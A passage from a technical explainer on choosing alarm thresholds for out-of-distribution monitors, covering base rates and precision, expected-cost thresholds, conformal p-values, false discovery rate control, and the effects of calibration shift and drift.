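With the same thresholds, the runway monitor detected nearly all of the noisy images but few of the slightly blurred ones. In the example, the detection rate also changes with the average score of the OOD inputs when the threshold stays at 1.645.

| Average score of the OOD inputs | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% |
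| 3 | 5% | 9% |
| 4 | 5% | 1% |

Averaging the FNR over several kinds of OOD input hides these differences. If half of the OOD inputs have scores centred on 1 and the other half on 4, the overall FNR is 37%, almost the same as for a single kind centred on 2. But the monitor would miss three quarters of the first kind, and if that kind became more common, the overall FNR would rise even with the monitor unchanged.

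Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to the common practice of setting a separate threshold for each OOD dataset in a benchmark. In the example, detecting 95% of OOD inputs requires a threshold of −0.645 when their scores are centred on 1, which gives an FPR of 74%, and a threshold of 2.355 when they are centred on 4, which gives an FPR of 1%. No deployed monitor could have both FPRs, because it must apply one threshold to all inputs.

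Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its ROC curve. To lower both error rates, the designer needs a score that separates the two groups better, which gives a higher curve. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the means must be at least 3.3 standard deviations apart to keep both error rates at or below 5%, and at least 4.7 apart for 1%. The example monitor's means are 2 standard deviations apart.

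Combining two scores can improve the separation. Suppose a second score has the same two distributions as the first, with independent noise. Adding the scores and dividing by √2 keeps the normal scores at N(0,1) but moves the centre of the OOD scores from 2 to 2.83. With a threshold halfway between the means, both error rates fall from 15.9% to 7.9%. Scores computed from the same network are seldom independent, so the gain would usually be smaller.

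### Why most alarms can be false

About three quarters of the alarms were false in the earlier test set, where 200 of the 10,200 inputs were OOD. That share is higher when OOD inputs are rarer. Suppose a monitor with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10% checks 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. The base rate, meaning the proportion of inputs it should flag, is 0.1%.

- Of the 99,900 normal inputs, it flags 5%, which is 4,995 false alarms.
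- Of the 100 OOD inputs, it flags 90%, which is 90 correct alarms.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 / 5,085, or 1.8%. With *π* for the base rate,

precision = *π*(1 − FNR) / (*π*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *π*)FPR)

This argument is well known from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Axelsson found that this surprises most people, who overlook how rare the disease is.

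He then considered a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every attack, it needs an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct.

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful such a detector can be. The reason is easiest to see from the odds:

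correct alarms / false alarms = (*π* / (1 − *π*)) × (detection rate / FPR)

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% improves the odds that an alarm is correct by a ninth, while cutting the FPR to a tenth improves them tenfold. In Axelsson's network, with an FPR of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from about 66% to 58%. Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and he treated all attacks as one kind. These simplifications do not affect the arithmetic, but the results for a real system depend on its own base rate.

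Raising the threshold in the N(0,1) and N(2,1) example improves precision but makes the monitor miss many more OOD inputs. At a base rate of 0.1%, the threshold must be about 4.2 for half of the alarms to be correct, and at that threshold the monitor misses 98.5% of OOD inputs.

When OOD inputs are rare, the absence of an alarm is also less informative than it may seem. In the example with 4,995 false alarms, the monitor accepts 94,915 inputs, of which 10 are OOD, so 99.99% of its acceptances are correct. Without a monitor, a system that accepted every input would be correct 99.9% of the time.

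Detectors in other fields have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of attacks that take over an AI agent. One had an AUROC of 0.88, but with attacks in 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised about 12 false alarms for each correct one. The choice of normal test cases mattered about as much as the base rate, because several detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. An OOD monitor's FPR, and therefore its precision, can also change with the mix of normal inputs, even if the share of OOD inputs stays the same.

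The base rate may also change which of two detectors is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. The combination raises false alarms 9.4 times as often, so if 1% of images are AI-generated, 13% of its alarms are correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's. The paper recommends that users derive the threshold from their own base rate.

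### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

A monitor with low precision may still be worth having, depending on the costs of its errors. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between the two errors to that of a court, which may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Which error is worse depends on the consequences, so they wrote that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

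A designer who can put a figure on each error can calculate the best threshold. Let *C*<sub>FA</sub> be the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss. If an input has probability *P* of being OOD, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>, and accepting the input has an expected cost of *P* *C*<sub>M</sub>. The monitor should flag the input when

*P* *C*<sub>M</sub> > (1 − *P*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>

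By Bayes' rule, the odds *P* / (1 − *P*) are the likelihood ratio *L*(*x*) times the base-rate odds *π* / (1 − *π*). Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule: flag *x* when

*L*(*x*) > *k* = (*C*<sub>FA</sub> × (1 − *π*)) / (*C*<sub>M</sub> × *π*)

The cut-off *k* is the cost of a false alarm times the share of normal inputs, divided by the cost of a miss times the share of OOD inputs. A higher miss cost or base rate lowers *k*, so the monitor raises more alarms. Provost and Fawcett derive the same ratio from the ROC curve, as the slope of a line joining points of equal expected cost. If the curve is smooth and its slope steadily decreases, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is at the point where the curve has this slope.

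In the example, *L*(*s*) = exp(2*s* − 2), so the best threshold on the score is *τ* = 1 + ½ ln *k*. If the base rate is 0.1% and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, *k* is 0.999 and the threshold is almost exactly 1.0. If a miss costs only 100 times as much, *k* is 9.99 and the threshold rises to 2.15.

The table gives the expected cost over 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, counting each false alarm as 1.

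| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 2.33 | 990 | 63 | 63,900 | 7,280 |
| 2.15 | 1,580 | 56 | 57,500 | 7,170 |
| 1.645 | 4,990 | 36 | 41,100 | 8,610 |
| 1.0 | 15,850 | 16 | 31,700 | 17,400 |
| Flag everything | 99,900 | 0 | 99,900 | 99,900 |

At a threshold of 1.0, the monitor raises about 15,850 false alarms and 84 correct ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, this is still the best threshold, and it cuts the expected cost by more than two thirds. So low precision alone does not show that a monitor is bad or that its threshold is too low.

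Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, a monitor minimizes expected cost by flagging an input when its probability of being OOD exceeds *C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>), where *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> is the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, that threshold is about 0.1%.

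This form of the rule suits a monitor that outputs a probability, but the probability has to match the base rate in deployment. Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of normal and OOD inputs gives an input a 90% chance of being OOD, or odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, Elkan's correction reduces those odds to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The correction assumes that normal inputs and OOD inputs each look the same as they did in training. The monitor should still flag the input if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but not if it is only as bad as 100.

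The two costs also need to be measured from the same baseline. Suppose every stop delays a delivery robot, and the delay is a loss of 1 whether or not the stop was correct. If an OOD input would have caused a loss of 5, its *C*<sub>M</sub> is 4, because the alarm prevents that loss but adds the delay. Elkan found inconsistent baselines in a widely used dataset on bank loans, where the cost of refusing a loan depended on whether the customer would have repaid it, although the bank's cash flow was the same in both cases.

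The cost of a miss can change during use. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and that designers should build systems whose threshold can change with the stakes. For instance, a robot handling glass next to people might need a lower threshold than the same robot moving boxes in an empty warehouse.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to a monitor that should catch both unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions. Let *r*(*x*) be the expected loss from the model's prediction if the input is normal. Their best rule flags *x* when

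*r*(*x*) + *C*<sub>M</sub> × (*π* / (1 − *π*)) × *L*(*x*) > *C*<sub>FA</sub>

Here *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of rejecting any normal input, including one that the model would get wrong. If the model never errs on normal inputs, *r*(*x*) is zero and the rule reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise the monitor needs two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for the risk of error, and the base rate determines their relative weights. When OOD inputs are very rare, the risk of error outweighs unfamiliarity for all but the most unusual inputs.

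### When a monitor is better than none

A monitor lowers the expected cost if the losses it averts exceed the cost of its false alarms. Assume that every correct alarm averts the whole loss from a miss. The condition is then

*π* × detection rate × *C*<sub>M</sub> > (1 − *π*) × FPR × *C*<sub>FA</sub>

or, equivalently,

detection rate / FPR > (*C*<sub>FA</sub> × (1 − *π*)) / (*C*<sub>M</sub> × *π*)

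The right-hand side of the break-even condition is again *k*. The optimal rule compares *k* with the likelihood ratio of each input, while the break-even condition compares it with an average of that ratio over all the inputs the monitor flags. The condition is met when precision is at least *C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>), which is about 0.1% if *C*<sub>M</sub> is 1,000 times *C*<sub>FA</sub> and about 1% if it is 100 times *C*<sub>FA</sub>.

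At a threshold of 1.0, the example monitor's detection rate is 5.3 times its FPR. At a base rate of 0.1%, this gives a precision of 0.5%, and the monitor breaks even with using no monitor if a miss costs about 188 times as much as a false alarm. This is why, in the table, a threshold of 1.0 is the best choice when a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm but is worse than no monitor when a miss costs 100 times as much.

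The assumption that a correct alarm averts the whole loss is generous. If the fallback averts the loss only a fraction *q* of the time, *q* *C*<sub>M</sub> replaces *C*<sub>M</sub>. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the monitor at threshold 1.0 is worth having only if the fallback succeeds at least 19% of the time. An alarm that comes too late for the fallback to work counts as a correct detection in the FNR but averts no loss.

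Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated a break-even point for monitors of simulated robot arms. These monitors try to predict whether the robot will fail its task, and the fallback is to stop, reset and try again. A correct alarm saves the time that the robot would have wasted before reaching its time limit, while a false alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. The highest FPR at which such a monitor breaks even is

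(share that fail / share that succeed) × (saving from early stops / cost of a false alarm)

where the saving is an average over all failures and counts as zero when the monitor misses one.

In one of the main test conditions, 66 of 481 attempts failed, so failures were not especially rare. Even so, an imaginary detector that recognised every failure immediately could have an FPR of only 2.0–3.3% before it became worse than never intervening, because stopping a failed attempt early saves much less than repeating a successful one wastes. A real monitor, with its threshold set for a nominal FPR of 5%, did worse than never intervening. Real monitors did not beat no intervention in any of the 15 comparisons, although most of them did well on the usual measures of detection and timing.

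These results depend on a cost model in which a failure only wastes time. If a failure could break something or injure someone, a correct alarm would be much more valuable, and more false alarms would be acceptable. Whether an FPR of 5% is acceptable therefore depends on the application. It was too high for this robot, but it would be acceptable in the earlier example if one miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

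### Unknown costs and base rates

Designers often know neither the costs nor the base rate precisely. Franc and colleagues note that the costs may not share a unit, as when a false alarm wastes minutes and a miss causes injuries. The base rate can vary with the season, the place and the equipment.

If the designer can at least give plausible limits, the rule gives a range of thresholds. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, negative cases, which here would be normal inputs, are five times as common as positive ones. A false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a miss between $200 and $250. The cut-off *k* is therefore between 5 × 10 / 250 = 0.2 and 5 × 20 / 200 = 0.5. For the monitor with scores N(0,1) and N(2,1), the best threshold would be between 0.2 and 0.65. Across that range, the FPR falls from 42% to 26% and the FNR rises from 4% to 9%. Provost and Fawcett suggest checking whether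 the same detector is best across the whole range. If it is, more precise figures would only help fine-tune the threshold.

Costs and base rate enter *k* as a product, so when OOD inputs are rare, dividing the base rate by ten has nearly the same effect as dividing the cost of a miss by ten. Either change raises the example monitor's best threshold by about 1.15. If a designer sets the threshold at 1.0, expecting a base rate of 0.1% and a cost ratio of 1,000, but the true base rate is 0.01%, using the monitor is worse than having no monitor.

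A threshold between the extremes limits the excess cost. In the table, a threshold of 1.645 is not the best for either cost ratio, but its expected cost is within about 30% of the lowest possible when a miss costs 1,000 and within about 20% when a miss costs 100. A useful report would therefore give both error rates at several thresholds, along with the expected cost over the plausible range of cost ratios.

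The other approach is to limit one error and minimise the other. The designer may decide, for example, that the monitor can flag at most 5% of normal inputs, and then choose the score with the highest detection rate at that FPR. This doesn't require knowing the costs or the base rate, although someone still has to choose the limit. Limiting false alarms is usually easier than limiting misses. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) observes that balancing the two error rates requires OOD examples, but normal examples are enough to set a tolerable FPR. The accuracy of that FPR depends on the number of examples. Limiting the FNR also requires OOD examples, and the limit holds only for the kinds of OOD input they represent.

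Franc and colleagues also set limits on both error rates and, within them, minimise the model's mistakes on the normal inputs that the monitor accepts. In one artificial test, they required the system to accept at least 70% of normal inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, which here means an FPR of at most 30% and an FNR of at most 20%. A score based only on the model's risk of error could not meet both limits at any threshold. The monitor with N(0,1) and N(2,1) scores could meet them, but it could not achieve an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, because that point lies above its ROC curve. To solve this, the designer would have to relax a limit or find a better score.

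If people must check each alarm, their capacity may be the limit, which Provost and Fawcett treat as a cap on the total number of alarms. If reviewers can check 1,000 alarms per 100,000 inputs and the base rate is 0.1%, the example monitor needs a threshold of about 2.34 and would catch 37 of the 100 OOD inputs. Under such a cap, the threshold depends on the base rate because correct alarms also use up capacity, but the effect is small when OOD inputs are rare.

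Choosing an FPR limit implies a judgement about costs, even if nobody has discussed them. At a threshold of 1.645, the likelihood ratio in the example is 3.6. With a base rate of 0.1%, that threshold is optimal only if a miss costs about 275 times as much as a false alarm, or about 27 times as much with a base rate of 1%. A designer who has settled on an FPR of 5% can calculate the implied cost ratio in this way and ask the people responsible for the system whether they agree with it.

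## Setting the threshold from normal data alone

A designer who has plenty of normal data but no OOD examples, and who doesn't know the base rate or the costs, can still fix the false positive rate but must accept whatever false negative rate results.

### The percentile rule

The usual procedure is short:

1. Train the model and settle on an OOD score.
2. Set aside a calibration set of normal inputs that played no part in training the model or building the score.
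3. Score every calibration input.
4. Put the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores, so that 5% of them lie above it.

If normal inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the monitor will flag about 5% of them. For a 1% false positive rate, the designer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile instead of the 95th.

This procedure uses no OOD inputs, so it fixes the FPR but guarantees nothing about the FNR. In the earlier example with bell curves, 1.645 is the 95th percentile of the scores on normal data, and the FNR at that threshold ranged from 1% to 74% depending on the kind of OOD input. The rule would give the same FPR even if the score were a random number. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound on the FPR of a threshold set this way, and notes that controlling false positives does not by itself bound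 the FNR.

The rule is still better than common practice in anomaly detection, the wider field of detecting unusual data of any kind. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026), people often choose thresholds by intuition or by looking at a plot, and then cannot say how often they will flag a normal observation by mistake.

### Conformal p-values

The percentile rule gives "about 5%". A small adjustment makes the average FPR exact enough to prove, even for a small calibration set. The monitor compares the new score *s* with *n* calibration scores and computes a conformal p-value:

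*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when *p* is at most the target rate *α*. Suppose 20 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input. Then *p* = (20 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 2.1%, so the monitor raises an alarm if the target is 5% but not if it is 1%.

The direction of the inequality depends on whether unusual inputs get high or low scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, worked out much of the theory for scores that are low for unusual inputs, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, use scores that are high for unusual inputs but print the inequality in the wrong direction, so anyone who copies their formula will flag the most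 ordinary inputs.

The proof that the average FPR is at most *α* takes a few lines. Suppose the new input is normal. Its score and the *n* calibration scores are then *n* + 1 draws from the same distribution, and no draw is special. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. When it is the *r*th highest, *r* − 1 calibration scores exceed it, so *p* = *r* / (*n* + 1). An alarm therefore needs *r* ≤ *α*(*n* + 1). Write *k* for *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down. Of the *n* + 1 equally likely ranks, *k* lead to an alarm, so

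P(alarm | normal input) = *k* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

A tie adds to the count of calibration scores "at least as high", which raises *p* and can only prevent alarms.

The argument requires the *n* + 1 inputs to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them was equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The argument requires no assumption about the model, the quality of the score or the shape of the score's distribution.

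The monitor doesn't need to compute p-values, because flagging at *p* ≤ *α* is the same as flagging every score above the *k*th highest calibration score. With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% target, *k* is 50, which puts the threshold almost exactly where the percentile rule does.

The two differ when the target is very low. A new input that scores above every calibration input gets the smallest possible p-value, 1 / (*n* + 1), so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration inputs. With 998, the monitor could never raise an alarm, so its FPR would be 0% and its FNR 100%. The minimum is 19 inputs for a target of 5%, 99 for 1% and 9,999 for 0.01%.

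### What one calibration set delivers

The proof averages over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, but a deployed monitor has only one. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring inputs, the threshold will be too low, and the monitor will raise too many false alarms for as long as the threshold stays in place. Bates and colleagues point out that the average guarantee is much more reassuring about many researchers with different data than about any one of them.

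The size of the error is predictable. For any calibration input, consider the share of all normal inputs that score higher than it does. If the scores are continuous, this share is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the *k*th highest calibration score, so the realised FPR is the *k*th smallest of *n* such random numbers. It follows a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*, whose mean is *k* / (*n* + 1) and whose standard deviation is roughly √(*α*(1 − *α*) / *n*). For a target of 5%:

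| Calibration inputs | Average FPR | Standard deviation | Chance that the FPR exceeds 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 2.2 points | 17% |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 points | under 1% |
| 9,999 | 5% | 0.2 points | practically none |

Sets of 100 and 1,000 inputs behave almost identically to the first two rows.

For lower targets, the spread is larger relative to the target, because fewer calibration scores lie near the threshold. The relative error is about 1 / √*k*. With 999 inputs and a target of 0.1%, *k* is 1 and the standard deviation is as large as the target itself. About one calibration set in seven gives an FPR above 0.2%. The designer would need about 50,000 inputs to get the same relative precision at 0.1% that 999 inputs give at 5%. With 999 inputs, the 0.1% guarantee holds on average across calibration sets, but the designer can't rely on any one set to meet it.

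Novello and colleagues checked the Beta distribution on real images. They divided the roughly 530,000 extra images in SVHN, a collection of house numbers, into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. They used each set to calibrate a monitor with a target FPR of 10%, then measured its FPR on the remaining 520,000 or so images. The 53 rates varied around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had nearly the parameters the theory predicts. For sets of this size, the predicted standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so about 95% of them should give an FPR between 9.4% and 10.6%. The conditions were ideal, since the calibration and test images came from the same collection.

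### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

A designer who wants 90% confidence that the realised FPR is at most 5% can target a lower average FPR. By the Beta distribution, the threshold should be the 41st highest of 999 calibration scores instead of the 50th, which gives an average FPR of 4.1%. With 99 scores, it should be the second highest instead of the fifth, which gives an average of 2%.

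The extra confidence requires a higher threshold, which misses more OOD inputs. If normal scores follow N(0,1) and OOD scores follow N(2,1), the FNR rises from 36% to about 40% with 999 normal inputs and to about 52% with 99. Collecting more normal data is often a better way to get the same confidence than accepting the higher FNR.

This calculation covers one threshold, fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also give corrections that raise each p-value so that the guarantee covers all thresholds at once, which lets the designer move the threshold later. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. A simpler bound, used in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, adds the same margin at every threshold. Under the same conditions, that margin is 3.9 percentage points, which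 is too large for a target false positive rate of 1%.

Novello and colleagues applied such a correction to published results on OpenOOD, a standard set of OOD tests. They replaced each measured FPR with an upper limit that holds with 99% confidence, then recalculated the AUROC and the FPR at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD images. They call the results conformal AUROC and conformal FPR. The table shows results for three scores, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and OOD images that resemble it.

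| Score | AUROC | Conformal AUROC | FPR at 95% detection | Conformal FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 87.68% | 86.56% | 53.57% | 55.80% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.72% | 85.49% | 46.22% | 48.44% |
| Distance to nearest training image | 90.70% | 89.69% | 34.54% | 36.65% |

The correction typically lowers the AUROC by one or two percentage points. This drop is modest, but new methods often beat the previous best on this benchmark by only a fraction of a point. The correction lowers nearly all scores by a similar amount, so it rarely changes which method ranks first. It also doesn't show that a small lead is luck, because the competing methods ran on the same images and share most of the sampling error. The correction accounts for the finite sample of normal images but not for the finite sample of OOD images used to estimate the detection rate.

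### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

An FPR of 5% still allows about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 normal inputs. If someone reviews a large batch together, such as a day's recordings from a fleet of vehicles, the designer can instead limit the false discovery rate (FDR). This is the expected share of alarms that are false, counting a batch without alarms as zero. The FDR is close to one minus the precision, but the designer can control it without knowing the base rate.

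The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of *m* inputs and an FDR limit *α*:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *αk* / *m*.
3. Flag the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no *k* qualifies.

For example, with a batch of 1,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, the procedure flags 12 inputs if the 12th smallest p-value is just under 0.0012 (0.1 × 12 / 1,000) and no larger *k* qualifies. If nearly all of the batch is normal, about 1.2 normal inputs should have p-values that small by chance, which is a tenth of the 12 alarms.

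All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set distorts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the FDR within its limit. Other ways of using the p-values are less robust. Fisher's test, for example, pools them to decide whether a batch contains any unusual input. When its nominal error rate is 5% and the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, its actual false alarm rate is about 20%.

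FDR control is a weak guarantee when OOD inputs are rare. In a batch that contains none, every alarm is false, so any alarm makes the share of false alarms 100%. A 10% limit on the FDR then only caps the chance of raising any alarm at 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) stresses that the FDR is an average over batches, and that the share of false alarms in a particular batch can be much higher. The guarantee also fails if someone tries a limit of 5%, finds too few alarms and switches to 10%. The paper gives an upper bound on the share of false alarms in a single batch. With a chosen probability, the bound holds at every threshold simultaneously, so a reviewer can look at the data before choosing a threshold.

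The procedure also can't run until the whole batch has arrived, so it suits an overnight review but not a car that may have to brake in response to a single image. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions exist for inputs arriving one by one, but that they are more conservative in practice.

### When the limit leaves nothing to detect

A procedure that never raises an alarm has an FDR of zero, so staying within the FDR limit doesn't show that a procedure is useful. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) studied how many anomalies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can catch in *Beyond Validity*, and found that the calibration set alone can rule out success.

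With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and an FDR limit of 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / 1,001. The condition in step 2 can hold only if *k* is at least 10, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten. If the batch contains five anomalies, the procedure catches 3.1% of them on average, even with a perfect score, meaning one that ranks every anomaly above every normal input. With ten anomalies and a perfect score, it catches them all. In general, a perfect score is guaranteed to catch every anomaly only if *n* + 1 is at least 1 / (*απ*), where *π* is the share of anomalies in the batch. If that share is 0.1% and the FDR limit is 10%, this requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

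Detection was worse with real scores when Hennhöfer and Preisach ran three detectors on eight tabular datasets, with 2,000 calibration inputs and five anomalies in each batch of 100. The detection rate was below 15% for 17 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset. AUROC was a poor guide to the detection rate. One combination with an AUROC of 0.970 caught 4% of anomalies, while another with 0.867 caught 34%. The procedure flags only inputs with very small p-values, so the detection rate depends on how many anomalies score above nearly all normal inputs. In the first combination, 21% of anomalies exceeded the 99.5th percentile of the normal scores, compared with 42% in the second.

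An alarm can also depend on the other inputs in the batch. In a simulation, the procedure flagged a single anomaly 75% of the time in a batch of 25 and 45% of the time in a batch of 250, although the anomaly's p-value was the same in both.

The stricter guarantee lowers the detection rate further. In another simulation with 1,000 calibration inputs, the ordinary procedure caught 56% of anomalies, but its false discovery rate exceeded the 10% limit for 31% of calibration sets. Correcting the p-values for 90% confidence reduced that share to at most 2%, but the detection rate fell to 0.1%. With 5,000 calibration inputs, the corrected procedure caught 48% of anomalies and the ordinary one caught 61%. These tests did not involve image monitors, but the limits on p-values come from the sample sizes and apply to any score.

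A monitor can recover some detections by using information about where OOD inputs cluster, such as particular hours or locations. Simply giving those inputs lower p-values would break exchangeability and with it the guarantee. In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) instead pair each test input with an extra normal example and give both the same weight. They then estimate the number of false alarms from how often the normal example looks more unusual than the test input. The method kept the FDR within its limit in their experiments, but it needs one extra normal example for each input in the batch.

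### Calibration data that differ from normal use

All these guarantees assume that calibration inputs and normal inputs in use come from the same distribution. Suppose that normal scores in use are half a standard deviation higher than in calibration, perhaps because of a new camera. In the N(0,1) example, a threshold set for a 5% FPR then gives 12.6%. A threshold set for 0.1% gives about 0.5%, nearly five times its target, so the relative increase is largest for the strictest targets.

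*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) compared thresholds calibrated on training data with thresholds calibrated on held-out normal test data in 96 settings with images, text and documents. With a target FPR of 10%, the first flagged 19.4% of normal test inputs on average and the second flagged 10.0%. Balachandran traced the gap to the features, which varied more in the test data than in the training data. Correcting for a change in the features' average did not reduce the gap.

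The same problem affects monitors of language models. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests jailbreak detectors, warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may have a very different FPR on real users' messages. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the FPR of a monitor that uses a language model's internal features roughly doubled under each distribution shift.

The FPR can also be much higher in one condition than it is overall. If 90% of normal inputs are daytime images with an FPR of 3% and the rest are night images with an FPR of 23%, the overall rate is exactly 5%. The guarantee holds even though the monitor wrongly flags nearly a quarter of normal night images. If the vehicle starts to operate mostly at night, the overall rate rises towards 23%. A designer can calibrate a separate threshold for each condition if there is enough data for each.

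Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from one drive contain much less information than 1,000 images from different drives. The Beta distribution will therefore make the FPR look more certain than it is.

If the change is known and not too large, the designer can give more weight to the calibration inputs that resemble current use. Each input's weight is its probability density in current use divided by its density in the calibration data. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this restores the guarantee for a single input if the weights are right, but cannot help with conditions missing from the calibration set, such as snow when all the calibration data come from dry roads. Weighting can also reduce detections. Under a mild artificial shift, Hennhöfer and Preisach found a median detection rate of 9.9% without weights and 5.2% with estimated weights. Under a stronger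 shift, the median false discovery rate without weights reached about 25%, against a limit of 10%.

### Slow drift

A threshold that was right at launch can gradually become wrong as lenses get dirty, seasons change and users find new ways to use the system. If the normal scores in the example rise by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, an FPR of 5% becomes 12.6% after five months and 26% after ten. Downward drift is harder to notice, because false alarms become rarer while the monitor misses more out-of-distribution inputs.

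Recalibrating on recent inputs can fail because nobody has checked that they are all normal. If a tenth of them are OOD and have the highest scores, a threshold set at the 95th percentile falls in the middle of the OOD group and lets half of it through. Monitors that update themselves can fail more severely. Balachandran tested a type that stores examples it has flagged as OOD and compares new inputs with them. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, the monitor kept adding unusual normal inputs to the store until more than 90% of it was normal.

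He also proved a limit on any recalibration without labels. A rise in the number of high scores may mean that normal inputs have changed or that OOD inputs have arrived, and the unlabelled scores can be identical in the two cases. A monitor that must keep its FPR within *α* in the first case has to let some OOD inputs through in the second. In the worst case, if a share *π* of inputs are OOD, its detection rate cannot exceed

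*α* / (*π* + *α*(1 − *π*))

For an FPR limit of 10% and 5% OOD inputs, this is 69%. Balachandran's method estimates the share of OOD inputs cautiously and adjusts the threshold to match. Where drift had made the original threshold unsuitable, the method reduced the FPR to 4.2% on average, within the 10% limit, and kept a median of 67% of the detections that a threshold set with labels would have made. Alternatively, people can label a sample of recent inputs, which avoids the limit but takes regular work.

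### Reusing data for the score and the threshold

The proof assumes that the new score and the calibration scores are interchangeable. That assumption fails if the designer also used the calibration inputs to build the score. In an extreme case, the score is the distance to the nearest stored training image. If the designer calibrates on those same images, every calibration score is zero because each image matches itself. The threshold is then zero, and the monitor flags every new input that isn't an exact copy of a stored image.

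The same mistake is easy to make in less obvious ways. A Mahalanobis distance uses averages and a covariance matrix computed from the training images, so those images tend to lie closer to the averages than new ones do. A designer might also try 20 scores, keep the one that performs best on the calibration set, and then set the threshold on that same set. The realised FPR will usually be above the target, and the calibration set can't be used to measure by how much.

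The remedy is to use separate data for each step. *The Signal in the Noise* combines two statistics into one score, using one part of its calibration set to estimate how each statistic is distributed and the other to calibrate the combined score. This split leaves fewer inputs for setting the threshold, which widens the Beta distribution. Hennhöfer and colleagues add that the guarantee cannot apply to some common anomaly detectors, because they do not score new data with a function that stays fixed after training.

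### Several checks joined by "or"

Many monitors, like the runway monitor with its four image properties, run several checks and raise an alarm if any one fails. Suppose four checks each have an FPR of 1% and their false alarms are independent. A normal input passes all four with probability 0.99⁴ = 96.1%, so the monitor flags about 3.9% of normal inputs. With 20 such checks, it would flag 18%.

Real checks are seldom independent. If all four tended to flag the same normal images, the combined FPR would be closer to 1%. It can never exceed the sum of the separate rates, which is 4% here. A designer who wants a combined FPR of at most 1% can therefore set each check to 0.25%. This works however the checks depend on each other, but each check then needs at least 399 calibration inputs and misses more out-of-distribution inputs.

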